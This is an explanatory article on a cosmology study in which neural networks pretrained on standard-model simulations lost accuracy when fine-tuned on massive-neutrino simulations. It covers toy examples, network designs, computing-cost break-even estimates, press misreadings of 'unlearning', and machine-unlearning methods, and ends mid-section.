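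estimate = average estimate + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇₉

where each φ is the contribution of one of the 79 values in the spectrum. To find a contribution, SHAP compares the network's output with and without that value, averaged over many combinations of the others. A positive φ means that the value pushed the estimate up. Values whose contributions vary widely from one universe to the next have the most influence.

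The researchers compared a network pretrained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations with the one fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations. Both used the marked spectrum.

| Parameter | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| σ8 | Small scales have a strong influence; more power there raises the estimate | More power on small scales lowers the estimate; larger scales matter more |
| Mν | Not yet estimated | Small scales have a strong influence; more power there raises the estimate |
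| Ωm | Both small and large scales matter | Small scales matter less; the large-scale pattern is mostly unchanged |

Small scales now affect the network's estimate of σ8 less and its estimate of Mν more, and the direction of their effect on σ8 reverses. This is the unlearning the paper describes: the network gives up part of its old method for estimating σ8 and must learn to use other parts of the spectrum, with only 50 examples. The effects of Ωm also overlap with those of neutrino mass, according to the preprint, but much of what the network had learned about Ωm came from large scales and was retained.

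The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. The most useful missing comparison is with a network trained from scratch on the same 50 simulations. If its σ8 estimate also fell as small-scale power rose, any network would have to learn the reversal to do the new task. The harm would then come from how much the pretrained network had to change and how incompletely it did so, which the SHAP plots don't measure.

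The signs are also hard to interpret. In the plot, more small-scale power raises the estimate of Mν, although one would expect it to lower the estimate because neutrinos suppress that power. The preprint does not explain this. The expectation comes from ordinary power and may not hold for marked power, which gives more weight to the emptiest regions. Neighboring values in the spectrum also contain much of the same information, and a network can use one to offset another. The shift in which scales matter is therefore better evidence than the sign of any single value's effect.

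### A toy example with two inputs

The following example uses invented numbers and is far simpler than the study's network, but it shows how earlier training can hinder later learning.

Suppose that each universe has a clustering strength σ and a neutrino effect ν, and that the network receives two signals:

s = σ − ν  (small scales)

l = σ + noise  (large scales)

The network estimates σ as a × s + b × l, and training adjusts the weights (a, b). In pretraining ν is always zero, so s equals σ exactly, but l is noisy. Training therefore settles near (1, 0), which gives the large scales almost no weight.

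Once ν varies, s is no longer a reliable guide to σ. If the noise is small compared with ν, the best weights are close to (0, 1), and s is most useful for estimating ν, by subtracting it from l.

A fresh network starts near (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from the new solution. The pretrained network starts at (1, 0), and its distance is √2, or about 1.41. If fine-tuning stops halfway, the pretrained network has weights (½, ½). Leaving out the noise, its estimate is

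½(σ − ν) + ½σ = σ − ν/2

It still counts half of the neutrino effect as weaker clustering.

Distance alone doesn't explain the pretrained network's disadvantage, though. A fresh network whose training stops halfway has weights (0, ½) and outputs σ/2, which is often a larger error. The pretrained network is at a disadvantage because a few examples don't correct its mistake.

Take the extreme case of one neutrino simulation, with σ = 1 and ν = 0.2. Without noise, the signals are s = 0.8 and l = 1. Standard training on a single example changes the two weights in proportion to the two signals, and stops when the estimate is right. Both networks can fit this example perfectly. They do less well on a new universe with σ = 1 and ν = 0.4:

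| Network | Starting weights | Weights after one example | Estimate of σ (true value 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | (0, 0) | (0.49, 0.61) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pretrained | (1, 0) | (1.10, 0.12) | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The pretrained network's first output on the training example was already close, at 0.8. A small increase in both weights corrected the error, and the network still relied almost entirely on s. The fresh network learned only from that example and split the weight fairly evenly between the two similar signals, which happens to be nearer the right answer.

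A second noise-free simulation with a different neutrino effect would bring both networks to (0, 1) and remove the handicap. The gap in the real study was also widest with the smallest training sets. The toy version cannot explain the directions in the SHAP plots, however, because its weight on s falls toward zero without changing sign, and a larger s lowers its estimate of ν.

### What happened without the small scales

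If small-scale overlap causes the confusion, removing the small scales should eliminate it. According to ScienceBlog's account of the journal version, the team tried this and the confusion disappeared, which the article calls "about as clean a smoking gun as cosmology tends to offer." The article doesn't give the scale at which the team cut the spectrum or the errors before and after the cut.

Those errors matter because negative transfer could disappear in two ways. The pretrained network might improve until it matches the fresh one, or both might get worse until they are equally bad, since the cut removes the part of the spectrum with the most information about neutrino mass. Massara and colleagues found that by the smallest scales in the network's input, the ordinary spectrum adds little new information, while the marked spectrum is still adding more. If both networks got worse, the outcome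 would resemble the study's result with the ordinary spectrum, where pretraining did not harm the Mν estimate but neither network could estimate Mν well.

Either outcome would be evidence that small scales cause the problem, but only the first would make the cut useful for measuring neutrino mass.

Cutting off the small-scale end of a marked spectrum leaves some small-scale information behind. The mark at each point depends on the average density around it, within 10 megaparsecs divided by h in the version that Massara and colleagues favored. Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak note that this smoothing mixes small-scale information into large scales. If the confusion vanished anyway, the remaining information was either too weak to cause it or affected the spectrum in a way that the network did not confuse with the effect of σ8.

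## Did the study propose unlearning as the remedy?

No, Krishnaraj and colleagues used "unlearn" for the part of fine-tuning that causes the loss of accuracy. They tested a different network design as a remedy, and it only partly worked. The idea that AI should unlearn old physics comes from the press release's headline, which some news sites turned into advice.

### From a description to a headline

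The preprint mentions unlearning four times, always to describe the same event. During fine-tuning, the network "has to unlearn some of these features," which it had associated with σ8, and use them for Mν instead. The researchers attribute the worse estimates to this reassignment.

Only a pretrained network needs to unlearn in this sense, because a network trained from scratch has no earlier association to undo. If the pretrained network kept its old rule for σ8, it would keep mistaking heavy neutrinos for weak clustering, so it is fair to say that it must unlearn something. But fine-tuning already forces that change, and the preprint does not recommend any extra step to bring it about.

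The journal's publisher, Sissa Medialab, headlined its press release "To discover new physics, AI may need to 'unlearn' the old one." The word "unlearn" appears nowhere else in the release. Krishnaraj, quoted in it, calls the problem "something we need to be aware of and try to mitigate," and does not name a method. SciTechDaily's *AI Learned the Rules of the Universe and That Became a Problem* (2026), a reworked version of the release, includes her remark but not the word "unlearn."

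One page of Sissa Medialab's list of press coverage has ten headlines. Three repeat the release's headline, and two replace "may need to" with "must." An Italian headline translates as "AI can look for new physics, but it must forget something." The other four don't mention unlearning or forgetting.

*Chcą rozwiązać największe tajemnice fizyki. Przeszkodą jest nasza wiedza* (2026), on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, also changes "may" to "must", stating in its opening paragraph that AI must unlearn the old physics to discover the new. ScienceBlog has a similar headline, but its article correctly explains that the network had to reassign features it had learned, and "that unlearning cost it dearly."

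Developments Today's *AI May Need to 'Unlearn' Old Physics to Discover New Cosmic Laws* goes furthest, listing as a key takeaway that the researchers suggest developing methods to help AI unlearn irrelevant knowledge. Neither the preprint nor the press release contains that suggestion. "Irrelevant" is also the wrong word, because what the network learned about σ8 is correct for universes without neutrino mass and partly correct for the others.

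### Three network designs

The researchers looked for a way to reduce negative transfer by comparing three methods of passing knowledge from the ΛCDM simulations to the neutrino simulations. Each method used a network pretrained on 22,000 ΛCDM universes.

| Design | What carries over from pretraining | What fine-tuning can change | Result in the neutrino tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy node | The whole network, including an unused output for the new parameter | Every weight | Best of the three; total error always lower than training from scratch |
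| No dummy node | Everything except the new output, which starts from random weights | Every weight | Worse than the dummy node when simulations are plentiful |
| Frozen layers with a new network on top | Ten features | Only the new network | Worst overall; about as good as the others below roughly 100 simulations |

For the frozen design, the researchers narrowed the last hidden layer of the pretrained network to ten neurons, the number that worked best. They ran each neutrino spectrum through this network with its weights fixed and recorded the ten numbers that came out. A new network then learned to estimate all six parameters from those ten numbers, without receiving the original 79 values.

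Krishnaraj and colleagues found that freezing the pretrained weights often caused severe negative transfer. They singled out only this design as raising even the total error above that of a network trained from scratch. They attribute this to the frozen weights holding the network to a description of the universe that fits ΛCDM too closely. Pretraining optimized the ten features only for inferring the five standard parameters in universes with massless neutrinos. If a universe with heavy neutrinos and one with a low σ8 produce the same ten feature values, no network placed on top can tell them apart.

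The toy example with two signals shows how strict this limit can be. There, the pretrained network relied almost entirely on the small-scale signal, s = σ − ν, and ignored the large-scale signal l. Freezing it leaves the new network with little besides s. Suppose that σ and ν vary independently, each following a bell curve, with variances V(σ) and V(ν). The lowest mean squared error that any network can then reach for σ is

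V(σ) × V(ν) / (V(σ) + V(ν))

If the two variances are equal, half the variance in σ remains unexplained. More neutrino simulations would not help, because the missing information is in l. A network that can still adjust its weight on l doesn't have this limit. The study's frozen network passed on ten features, so it lost less information, but that loss was also permanent.

With fewer than about 100 neutrino simulations, the frozen design performed about as well as the others. The preprint doesn't explain why, but probably every design is then limited mainly by the lack of examples. A new network with ten inputs also has fewer weights to learn. With no hidden layer, it would need 66 to estimate six parameters, compared with 480 for a network that takes in all 79 values. Fewer weights make it harder to memorize the quirks of a small training set, which partly makes up for the lost information.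 With more simulations, the other designs can use the detail that the frozen one lacks.

A method called *REFINE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps the old features but adds a way around them. Its estimate has two parts:

estimate = v · (transferred features) + u × h(original input)

Here h is a small new network that reads the original input and is trained along with the weights v and u. In the toy example, h could learn to use l while the old feature supplied s. According to the theory behind the method, h should be larger when the best weighted sum of the old features leaves more of the correct answer unexplained. Nothing has to be forgotten, because the new part can correct the old one. Krishnaraj and colleagues did not test this kind of design.

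The advantage of the dummy node is harder to explain. The pretraining score doesn't depend on the node, so the node cannot influence what the hidden layers learn. Fine-tuning should begin with the same sort of hidden layers and an untrained output for neutrino mass, with or without the node. The researchers don't isolate the node's effect.

One possible explanation for the gap is a difference in starting weights. The training algorithm, AdamW, can shrink every weight slightly at each step, including those of an unused node. With common settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01), 100 passes through 22,000 simulations in batches of 32 would halve the node's weights. Its first estimates of neutrino mass would then be closer to the middle of the range than those of a node with fresh random weights, and starting closer to the middle may disturb the rest of the network less. Differences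 in the automatically chosen settings could also explain the gap.

The preprint's abstract attributes the best performance to "bottleneck structures," its term for the dummy nodes. The term is confusing because a bottleneck usually means a narrow layer that information has to pass through, and the design with such a layer performed worst.

### What the best design left unsolved

The dummy node did not prevent negative transfer, since the pretrained networks that did worse on σ8 and Mν with the marked spectrum already had one. The other two designs could make the losses larger, so the dummy node was the least harmful of the three. ScienceBlog overstates its success by describing the dummy nodes as room "for the new physics to colonize later".

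The graphs also show how large the "severe" effect is. With the marked spectrum, the typical error on neutrino mass ranges from roughly 0.19 to 0.26 eV across all designs and training set sizes. A network that ignored its input and always answered the midpoint would have an error of 0.29 eV. The choice of design therefore changes the error by at most about 0.07 eV. That is small compared with the full range of 1 eV, but it is most of the 0.10 eV improvement that the marked spectrum offers over such a network.

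The preprint graphs all three designs only for massive neutrinos. For its other tests, it shows only the dummy node, so the ranking of the designs might not hold for every kind of new physics. Freezing should do less harm where the old knowledge stays valid, as it mostly seems to for equilateral non-Gaussianity.

Krishnaraj and colleagues mention other ways to improve transfer, including using a different data summary. The ordinary power spectrum, galaxy clustering and gravitational lensing should make transfer easier, but only because they contain less information about neutrino mass. Switching to them to avoid negative transfer may therefore produce a network that measures neutrino mass badly.

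They also suggest combining simulations of different accuracy, citing work by Leander Thiele, Bayer and Naoya Takeishi. Saoulis and colleagues had already used this method to avoid running many demanding simulations, although the saving depended on the model's complexity and on how they measured performance. The approach could be useful for neutrinos because even a coarse simulation can include their mass. The study did not try pretraining a network on coarse neutrino runs, but such a network would have to separate Mν from σ8 from the beginning, to the extent that those runs reproduce the difference.

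The researchers do not list a more sophisticated network among the likely remedies. They expect networks that return a full range of probabilities to behave much like their simple one. Such a network might at least report a wide uncertainty when it cannot separate two parameters, but the preprint does not test whether a pretrained one would do so.

Bayer's comments to Lee are also about understanding the failure, and he does not propose forgetting. He says the network struggles when new physics "overlaps with directions it has already learned." Before anyone relies on a pretrained network for a new problem, he adds, "we need to understand what it has carried over." The team next plans to repeat the experiments in conditions closer to real surveys and find out which questions in cosmology benefit most from transfer.

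Since the failure follows a known overlap, researchers can check for this risk before pretraining. They can use a few simulations to calculate how a new parameter changes the chosen summary, then compare that change with the effects of the standard parameters. A strong overlap would indicate a risk of failure if the summary is sensitive to the new parameter.

Researchers can also prevent the loss without making any network forget anything. They can train a second network from scratch on the same neutrino simulations and, for each parameter, use whichever network does better on held-out universes. The preprint does not discuss this precaution. With the marked spectrum and few simulations, they would take Mν and σ8 from the new network and the other parameters from the pretrained one. Training another small network takes little computing compared with running simulations. However, the comparison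 requires enough held-out neutrino universes to show which network is better, and for neutrino mass this approach does no better than training from scratch.

### What "unlearning" could mean in practice

The headlines don't specify how to make a network unlearn. At least three methods are possible, and they differ in what the network already associates with σ8 when it begins training on neutrino simulations. In the toy example, the network estimates σ as a × s + b × l, and the right weights (a, b) once neutrinos have mass are close to (0, 1).

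| Meaning of "unlearning" | What researchers do | Toy weights when neutrino fine-tuning begins | Tested in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Train the pretrained network further on neutrino simulations | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Deliberate forgetting | Remove the old association, then fine-tune | (0, 0) | No |
| Wider training from the start | Vary neutrino mass during pretraining | Near (0, 1) | No |

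The preprint describes ordinary fine-tuning. The straightforward way to get more unlearning of this kind is to run more neutrino simulations, which transfer learning is supposed to reduce the need for.

Deliberate forgetting would add a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which researchers would weaken or erase the network's learned link between small-scale structure and σ8. They might use techniques from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data or knowledge from a model. The study includes only the extreme case, a network trained from scratch, which is equivalent to one that has forgotten everything. To improve on both that network and the pretrained one, researchers would have to remove only the misleading part of what the network has learned about σ8 and preserve what it has learned about the expansion rate and the other standard parameters,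 even though the same hidden neurons may serve several parameters.

Pretraining on a wider range of physics would prevent the misleading association from forming. If neutrino mass varies during pretraining, small-scale structure is no longer a reliable guide to σ8 alone, so training favors using large scales as well. This isn't strictly unlearning, because the network never learns the association. But researchers would have to choose in advance which new physics to include, and run more of the demanding simulations before fine-tuning.

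## How much does the shortcut save once every simulation is counted?

Pretraining saves a lot of computing when the ΛCDM simulations already exist, as they did for Krishnaraj and colleagues. If researchers have to run those simulations first, pretraining can save very little computing or use more than it saves. In the neutrino test, running 22,000 new ΛCDM simulations would take roughly nine times as much computing as the neutrino simulations they replace.

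The computing required matters because few groups can run enough simulations. Thiele (2026) reviews simulation-based inference in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* and calls training on a limited number of simulations the critical problem for using the method in these fields.

### What each part costs

A project like this one needs computing time to run ΛCDM simulations, run beyond-ΛCDM simulations and train the network. Researchers measure this time in core hours, also called CPU hours. One core hour is one processor core working for an hour.

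The first 44,100 Quijote simulations averaged about 790 core hours each, but that average covers very different runs. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues list 2,100 that track eight times as many particles as a standard run, and 8,000 that include neutrinos and track twice as many. If computing time is proportional to the number of particles, a standard ΛCDM run takes about 530 core hours and a neutrino run about 1,060. Both estimates are rough, but their ratio of about 2 matters more here.

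Modified-gravity simulations take more computing time because the program has to solve an additional equation, for the field that carries the extra force, at every time step. *Testing Gravity on Cosmological Scales* (2023) estimates that they take about 10 times as long as ΛCDM simulations. Quijote's modified-gravity runs also include neutrinos, according to its *Modified Gravity* page. If the neutrinos add only the work of tracking more particles, each run takes about 11 times as much computing time as a ΛCDM run. If they double all the work, it takes about 20 times as much.

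The choice of program changes these ratios a great deal:

- A simplified version of the extra equation reduces the slowdown to a factor of 2 or 3, according to *Testing Gravity on Cosmological Scales*.
- *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM* (2024) describes a program that saves time by updating the extra force less often than ordinary gravity. This works because the extra force is weak in the densest regions, where ordinary gravity changes fastest.
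- *Fast full N-body simulations of generic modified gravity* (2021) reports a run that took 40,000 seconds for ΛCDM and 116,000 for a modified-gravity model, a ratio of 2.9. The model was not f(R) but one in which gravity leaks into an extra dimension. For the same kind of simulation, this program was about 105 times faster than one established program and 300 times faster than another.

A faster program for simulating the new physics weakens the case for pretraining, because each simulation avoided saves less computing time.

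Training the network takes very little computation by comparison. If all 100 of the study's trial settings used the largest allowed network, and each trial made the maximum 1,000 passes through 22,000 simulations, training would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. A single core doing ten billion operations a second would finish in about 200 hours, less than half the time it would need for one standard Quijote simulation.

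### When pretraining pays for itself

Leaving out the small cost of training, pretraining saves computing if

P × c(ΛCDM) < (S − F) × c(new)

Here P is the number of ΛCDM simulations made for pretraining, and each c is the cost of one simulation. S is the number of new-physics simulations needed to reach a chosen accuracy from scratch, and F is the number needed after pretraining. Rearranging gives the lowest cost ratio at which pretraining breaks even:

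c(new) / c(ΛCDM) = P / (S − F)

Suppose that pretraining cuts the neutrino simulations needed from 1,400 to 140. This assumes that the saving is exactly tenfold and holds at the top of the study's range. Pretraining then avoids 1,260 neutrino runs. If researchers have to make 22,000 ΛCDM runs for pretraining, they save computation overall only when a neutrino run takes more than about 17 times as much computation as a ΛCDM run (22,000/1,260). With 2,000 ΛCDM runs, the ratio only has to exceed 1.6.

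The table below shows the same calculation for the other kinds of new physics, again assuming a tenfold saving. The preprint reports a near-tenfold saving only for neutrinos, so the other two rows are hypothetical.

| New physics | New-physics runs avoided | Estimated cost of a run, relative to ΛCDM | Break-even ratio with 2,000 ΛCDM runs | Break-even ratio with 22,000 ΛCDM runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
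| Massive neutrinos | 1,260 | About 2 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Modified gravity | About 1,290 | About 11 to 20 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | 630 | About 1 | 3.2 | 35 |

In the neutrino case, 22,000 new ΛCDM runs would take about 11.7 million core hours and save 1.3 million. To make up for the computing time spent on the pretraining set, nine separate extensions would have to share it, each needing as much computing time as neutrinos and saving the same amount.

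Pretraining on 2,000 runs does slightly better, cutting the total by roughly a fifth, from about 1.5 million core hours to 1.2 million. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it uses the near-tenfold saving in neutrino runs found for networks pretrained on 22,000 simulations. Just to break even, a network pretrained on only 2,000 would need to match the one trained from scratch with a 3.5-fold saving, which means using fewer than 400 neutrino runs.

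Pretraining on a large set of standard simulations is most likely to save computing overall for modified gravity, because each modified-gravity simulation takes so much of it. Savings are least likely for equilateral non-Gaussianity, whose simulations take about as much computing as ΛCDM ones, even though it is the only test where pretraining improved the estimate of the new physics. A researcher starting with no simulations would do better to run 700 non-Gaussian simulations than to run 2,000 standard ones first.

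This calculation changes if the ΛCDM simulations already exist. Quijote's *Big Sobol Sequence* page describes the collection the study used for pretraining, which the Quijote team made for machine learning in general. At 530 core hours each, its 32,768 simulations would have taken about 17 million core hours. They are free to other researchers, and the team has already computed the ordinary power spectrum for each one. For someone who needs only that spectrum, pretraining takes little more than a download and some network training, so each neutrino simulation avoided reduces the total computing time.

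The free collection is less useful if a project needs finer simulations than Quijote's. Researchers would then have to make a new, finer ΛCDM set, or pretrain on the coarse one and hope the network can adapt to better accuracy and new physics at the same time. Krishnaraj and colleagues did not test that combination, since their ΛCDM and beyond-ΛCDM simulations have similar resolution.

### The simulations that check the network

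The tenfold figure counts only the simulations used for training. The study also used 600 neutrino simulations for validation and testing, regardless of the training set's size. Including these, the total falls from 2,000 neutrino runs without pretraining to 740 with it, a 2.7-fold reduction. Counting the ΛCDM runs used for pretraining would make the reduction smaller.

A team with a small budget could set aside fewer simulations for testing, but it would then know the network's error less precisely. A network trained on 140 simulations needs testing at least as much as one trained on 1,400.

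### Using faster simulations for pretraining

Researchers can also reduce the computing needed for pretraining by using less accurate simulations. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, calculated how much computing this saves when the pretraining runs are counted. Masaya Yamamoto is at Princeton, and Bayer co-authored the JCAP study.

They pretrained on simulations from a fast, approximate gravity program that takes a small, fixed number of time steps. They then fine-tuned on simulations from CAMELS, a collection made for machine learning. Some CAMELS runs include only gravity, and others also follow gas, stars and black holes. All the simulations cover a small box with sides of 25/h megaparsecs.

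| Simulation | CPU hours per run |
|---|---|
| Fast program, 20 time steps | 1 |
| Fast program, 200 time steps | 9.5 |
| CAMELS, gravity only | 250 |
| CAMELS, with gas | 3,000 |

The networks took in the ordinary power spectrum and estimated two parameters, Ωm and σ8. Unlike the networks in the JCAP study, they returned a probability for every combination of values. Yamamoto and Bayer scored them with

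score = −(1/N) Σ log q(true values)

where q is the probability density that a network assigned to the true values, and N is 200 test simulations. A lower score is better. They compared how much computing it took to reach a score of 1 with and without pretraining. With 2,000 of the 20-step simulations for pretraining, the results were:

| Power spectrum in fine-tuning | Reduction in CAMELS simulations | Reduction in total computing |
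|---|---|---|
| Matter in gravity-only runs | About 90 percent | 8.8 times |
| Dark matter in runs with gas | 85 percent | 6.8 times |
| All matter in runs with gas | About 80 percent | 4.7 times |

The shortcut still saves computing time when every simulation is counted, because the pretraining simulations are so fast. All 2,000 take about 2,000 CPU hours in total, less than a single CAMELS run with gas. Avoiding eight gravity-only runs would also save enough time to make up for them.

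Pretraining on more accurate simulations did not always save computing. Yamamoto and Bayer also made 10,000 simulations with 200 time steps, which took about 95,000 CPU hours. Reaching the target score from scratch on gravity-only CAMELS runs takes only about 70,000 CPU hours, so pretraining on the more accurate set wastes computing there, however well it works. It still saved computing for the runs with gas, where avoiding 32 simulations is enough to offset the 95,000 hours.

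The more accurate set also had a benefit that the break-even rule leaves out. With 400 or more CAMELS simulations, networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on 20-step runs leveled off at a score of about 0.7. With gravity-only data, networks pretrained on the 200-step runs reached a lower, and better, score of 0.5, which typically means about 22 percent more probability density on the true values. Training from scratch did not reach that score with any number of simulations tested, so the difference can't be expressed as a number of simulations saved.

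These totals also leave out the simulations used for checking, 100 to choose settings and 200 for the final test. For the gravity-only runs, these 300 simulations would add 75,000 CPU hours to both sides of the comparison. The total would then be about 145,000 hours without the shortcut and 83,000 with it, and the saving would shrink from 8.8 times to about 1.7. If only the 100 simulations used to choose settings are counted, the saving is about 2.9 times.

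Fast simulations could make the approach save computing time for neutrinos too. Thiele, Bayer and Takeishi (2025), in *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI*, used the same fast program to approximate Quijote's ΛCDM simulations, with 10 to 100 times less computing per run. At that rate, 22,000 pretraining runs would take between 0.1 and 1.2 million core hours, less than the 1.3 million that a tenfold reduction in neutrino runs would save. Whether that reduction would hold is unknown, because nobody in these studies pretrained on approximate ΛCDM runs and then fine-tuned on accurate neutrino ones.

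Thiele and colleagues also found a method that makes better use of the fast simulations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the accurate set, but their method keeps training on both sets and learns to translate between them. With 10,000 fast simulations and between 100 and 1,000 accurate ones, it consistently did better than ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. They describe the improvement in the cosmology test as moderate, and it was largest with the fewest accurate simulations.

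### Why better accuracy is easier to learn than new physics

In Yamamoto and Bayer's tests, the parameters keep the same meaning throughout. Fine-tuning corrects the network for errors in the fast program and for the effects of gas, but it does not add a parameter to estimate.

Gas could have caused the same trouble as neutrinos. Exploding stars and black holes push gas out of dense regions, which reduces small-scale clumping much as a lower σ8 does. Citing the JCAP study, Yamamoto and Bayer recognized that this similarity might lead to negative transfer, but they saw no sign of it.

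That is encouraging for researchers who want to measure σ8 in simulations with gas. It is weaker evidence about measuring new physics, because the networks never had to estimate the strength of the gas effects. The equivalent in the neutrino test would be a network that estimates σ8 while neutrino mass varies but is not estimated. The networks in the gas test also used only the ordinary power spectrum, which caused no trouble with neutrinos either. A closer test would use a summary that is sensitive to gas and train the network to estimate σ8 and the gas effects together.

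The 8- to 15-fold saving that Saoulis, Piras and colleagues report in *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* also concerns accuracy, and its size depends partly on how success is measured. In a test with two parameters, a pretrained network needed about 800 maps of dark matter from gas simulations before its stated uncertainties were reliable, while a network trained from scratch needed 6,400, so the saving was eightfold. Judged only by the probability assigned to the true values, the saving would appear to be 32-fold, because the pretrained network did better with 200 maps than the other did with 6,400. With only 200 maps, however, the pretrained network was overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow.

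These simulations are also from CAMELS, so Yamamoto and Bayer's figures for CPU hours per run give a rough total. Each simulation provides 15 maps. If researchers use all 15, 6,400 maps require about 427 simulations with gas, or 1.3 million CPU hours. The pretrained network needs about 53 such simulations plus about 870 gravity-only runs for pretraining, or about 380,000 CPU hours in total. Pretraining therefore cuts the number of simulations with gas by a factor of eight, but total computing time by a factor of about 3.4. When the whole set of gas simulations was available, pretraining brought no improvement.

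Saoulis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference*, came closer to real observations by imitating data from the Kilo-Degree Survey, which maps matter through gravitational lensing. Their imitations included the survey's noise and irregular sky coverage. For pretraining, they made about 100,000 imitation observations from random maps with a realistic power spectrum, which are much faster to produce than simulations of gravity. They report that 60 full simulations were then enough for informative and reliable estimates, and that the method reduces the computing needed for simulations at least tenfold.

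That result again excludes the final test, which used 60 more simulations. Each full simulation also provided 80 imitation observations from different positions and with different noise, so the network had thousands of training examples. The network was much larger than the one in the JCAP study, yet training it took about 16 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Both sets of simulations varied the same seven cosmological parameters, including neutrino mass and w, so the network learned about massive neutrinos during pretraining and fine-tuning introduced no new physics. Even so, some of what it had learned was wrong for the full simulations. When fine-tuned on few of them, it kept the narrower uncertainties appropriate for the simpler maps. In one version of the method, its uncertainties took about 120 simulations to become as reliable as those of networks trained only on full simulations.

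These savings may not hold for neutrino mass or modified gravity. A new parameter can require a network to split one learned relationship into two, whereas more accurate simulations mostly require it to adjust relationships it has already learned.

### What the failure costs

Whether pretraining breaks even depends on which measure of accuracy the researcher chooses. For total error in the neutrino test with the ordinary spectrum, S − F is large. For neutrino mass alone, it is close to zero because pretraining barely changed the number of simulations needed, so pretraining would take more computation than it saves. With the marked spectrum and few neutrino simulations, S − F is negative, so the researcher needs extra neutrino simulations in addition to those used for pretraining.

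The preprint doesn't report how many extra runs the pretrained network would need. If, for example, a network trained from scratch needed 100 simulations to reach a given accuracy on neutrino mass and the pretrained one needed 150, the 50 extra runs would take about 53,000 core hours.

Researchers who notice the problem can avoid its effects by switching to a network trained from scratch on the same neutrino simulations, but they still don't get the saving they expected from the shortcut.

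The larger cost is in planning. Suppose a team expects a tenfold saving and runs 140 neutrino simulations for training instead of 1,400. If it wants the accuracy on neutrino mass that 1,400 would have given, it has to go back and run the other 1,260, at about 1.3 million core hours. It then pays the full price of training from scratch, about 1.5 million core hours, plus whatever it spent on pretraining:

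| Source of the ΛCDM simulations | Cost of pretraining runs, in core hours | Total with the full neutrino set |
|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | Almost none | 1.5 million |
| 2,000 made for the project | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 22,000 made for the project | 11.7 million | 13.1 million |

A team that pretrains on an existing collection of simulations mostly loses time, and it still gets better estimates of some standard parameters when simulations are few. A team that ran its own pretraining simulations to estimate neutrino mass would have wasted most of that computing.

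Detecting the problem also takes simulations. If a network's errors roughly follow a bell curve, a test on 30 simulated universes measures its typical error to within about 13 percent, and a test on 300 to within about 4 percent. If the pretrained network had a typical error of 0.22 eV and the fresh one 0.20 eV, chance could easily hide the difference in a test on 30 universes, although testing both networks on the same universes would help. A test set of 300 neutrino simulations takes about 320,000 core hours, more than twice as much as the 140 simulations used for training.

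## Could a network be made to forget the standard model on purpose?

Yes, and most of the methods take little computing, but deleting what the network learned about ΛCDM would not solve the neutrino problem. The rule it learned for σ8 is correct when neutrinos have no mass. It needs a rule that works with or without neutrino mass, and deleting the old one does not provide that. Nobody appears to have tried machine unlearning on a cosmological network, so the evidence on these methods comes from networks that classify images, process language or control simulated robots.

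### What machine unlearning removes

Machine unlearning is mostly used to remove private data or harmful content from a trained model. In exact unlearning, researchers retrain the model without the unwanted data, so no trace of it remains. In approximate unlearning, they edit the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. This takes much less computing, but gives weaker guarantees that the data's influence is gone.

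Exact unlearning of all the ΛCDM simulations would mean training from scratch, which gives up the saving from pretraining. Removing only some of them wouldn't help either. Neutrinos are massless in all 22,000 simulations, so a network trained on any subset would still learn the same rule for σ8, which is misleading when neutrinos have mass.

Gradient ascent is a common approximate method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on an example, and gradient ascent adjusts them to increase it. Here it would make the network worse at estimating σ8 in ΛCDM universes, where neutrinos are massless. But a network that handles neutrinos properly should still get σ8 right in those universes, because zero is the lowest mass in the range. In the toy example with two signals, the weights that work when neutrinos have mass also work well when they don't, so gradient ascent would drive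 the network away from those weights too.

### Forgetting before or during the new training

The closest test of the headline's advice comes from language models. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, on questions from one of five subjects: math, elementary science, sentiment, dentistry or psychology. While the model learned that subject, they made it unlearn one of the others, or all four at once, to see whether forgetting would help.

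They first scored each old example by how much it conflicted with the new task:

conflict = ½ Σ Fᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i after one training step on the old example, bᵢ is its value in a model already trained on the new task, and Fᵢ measures how much that weight matters to the new task. A high score means training on the old example moves important weights away from their values in the new-task model. The researchers then applied gradient ascent to the examples with the highest scores, using three schedules with equal amounts of unlearning.

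| When the model unlearned | Combinations where accuracy rose | Combinations where accuracy fell | Largest relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 10 | 14 | 73.9% |
| At random points during it | 8 | 17 | 13.1% |
| Once for every seven new examples | 23 | 2 | 4.5% |

In the worst case, unlearning before further training cut accuracy on the science questions from 43 percent to about 11 percent. Jiang and colleagues think such failures occurred because unlearning damaged basic knowledge that the later training depended on. Unlearning in small, regular doses worked much better, though the gains were modest. When the model unlearned all the other subjects this way, its average accuracy rose from 39.1 to 40.9 percent.

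A cosmologist could copy the regular schedule by unlearning one ΛCDM universe for every seven neutrino universes. This would need no new simulations. The scoring takes about as much computing as one extra pass through the examples considered for unlearning, which is very little for a network this small.

The method is still a poor match for the problem. Calculating the conflict score requires a network already trained on the new task, and a network trained on 50 neutrino simulations would give an unreliable score. The language model was also forgetting a separate subject, such as dentistry, to learn psychology, whereas each ΛCDM simulation trains the network on σ8 and the expansion rate at once. Researchers could apply gradient ascent to the σ8 error alone, but this would still alter hidden layers used for the other parameters. The loss of accuracy could be large, since in about half of the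 language tests the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the subject it was forgetting.

### Shrinking the old weights

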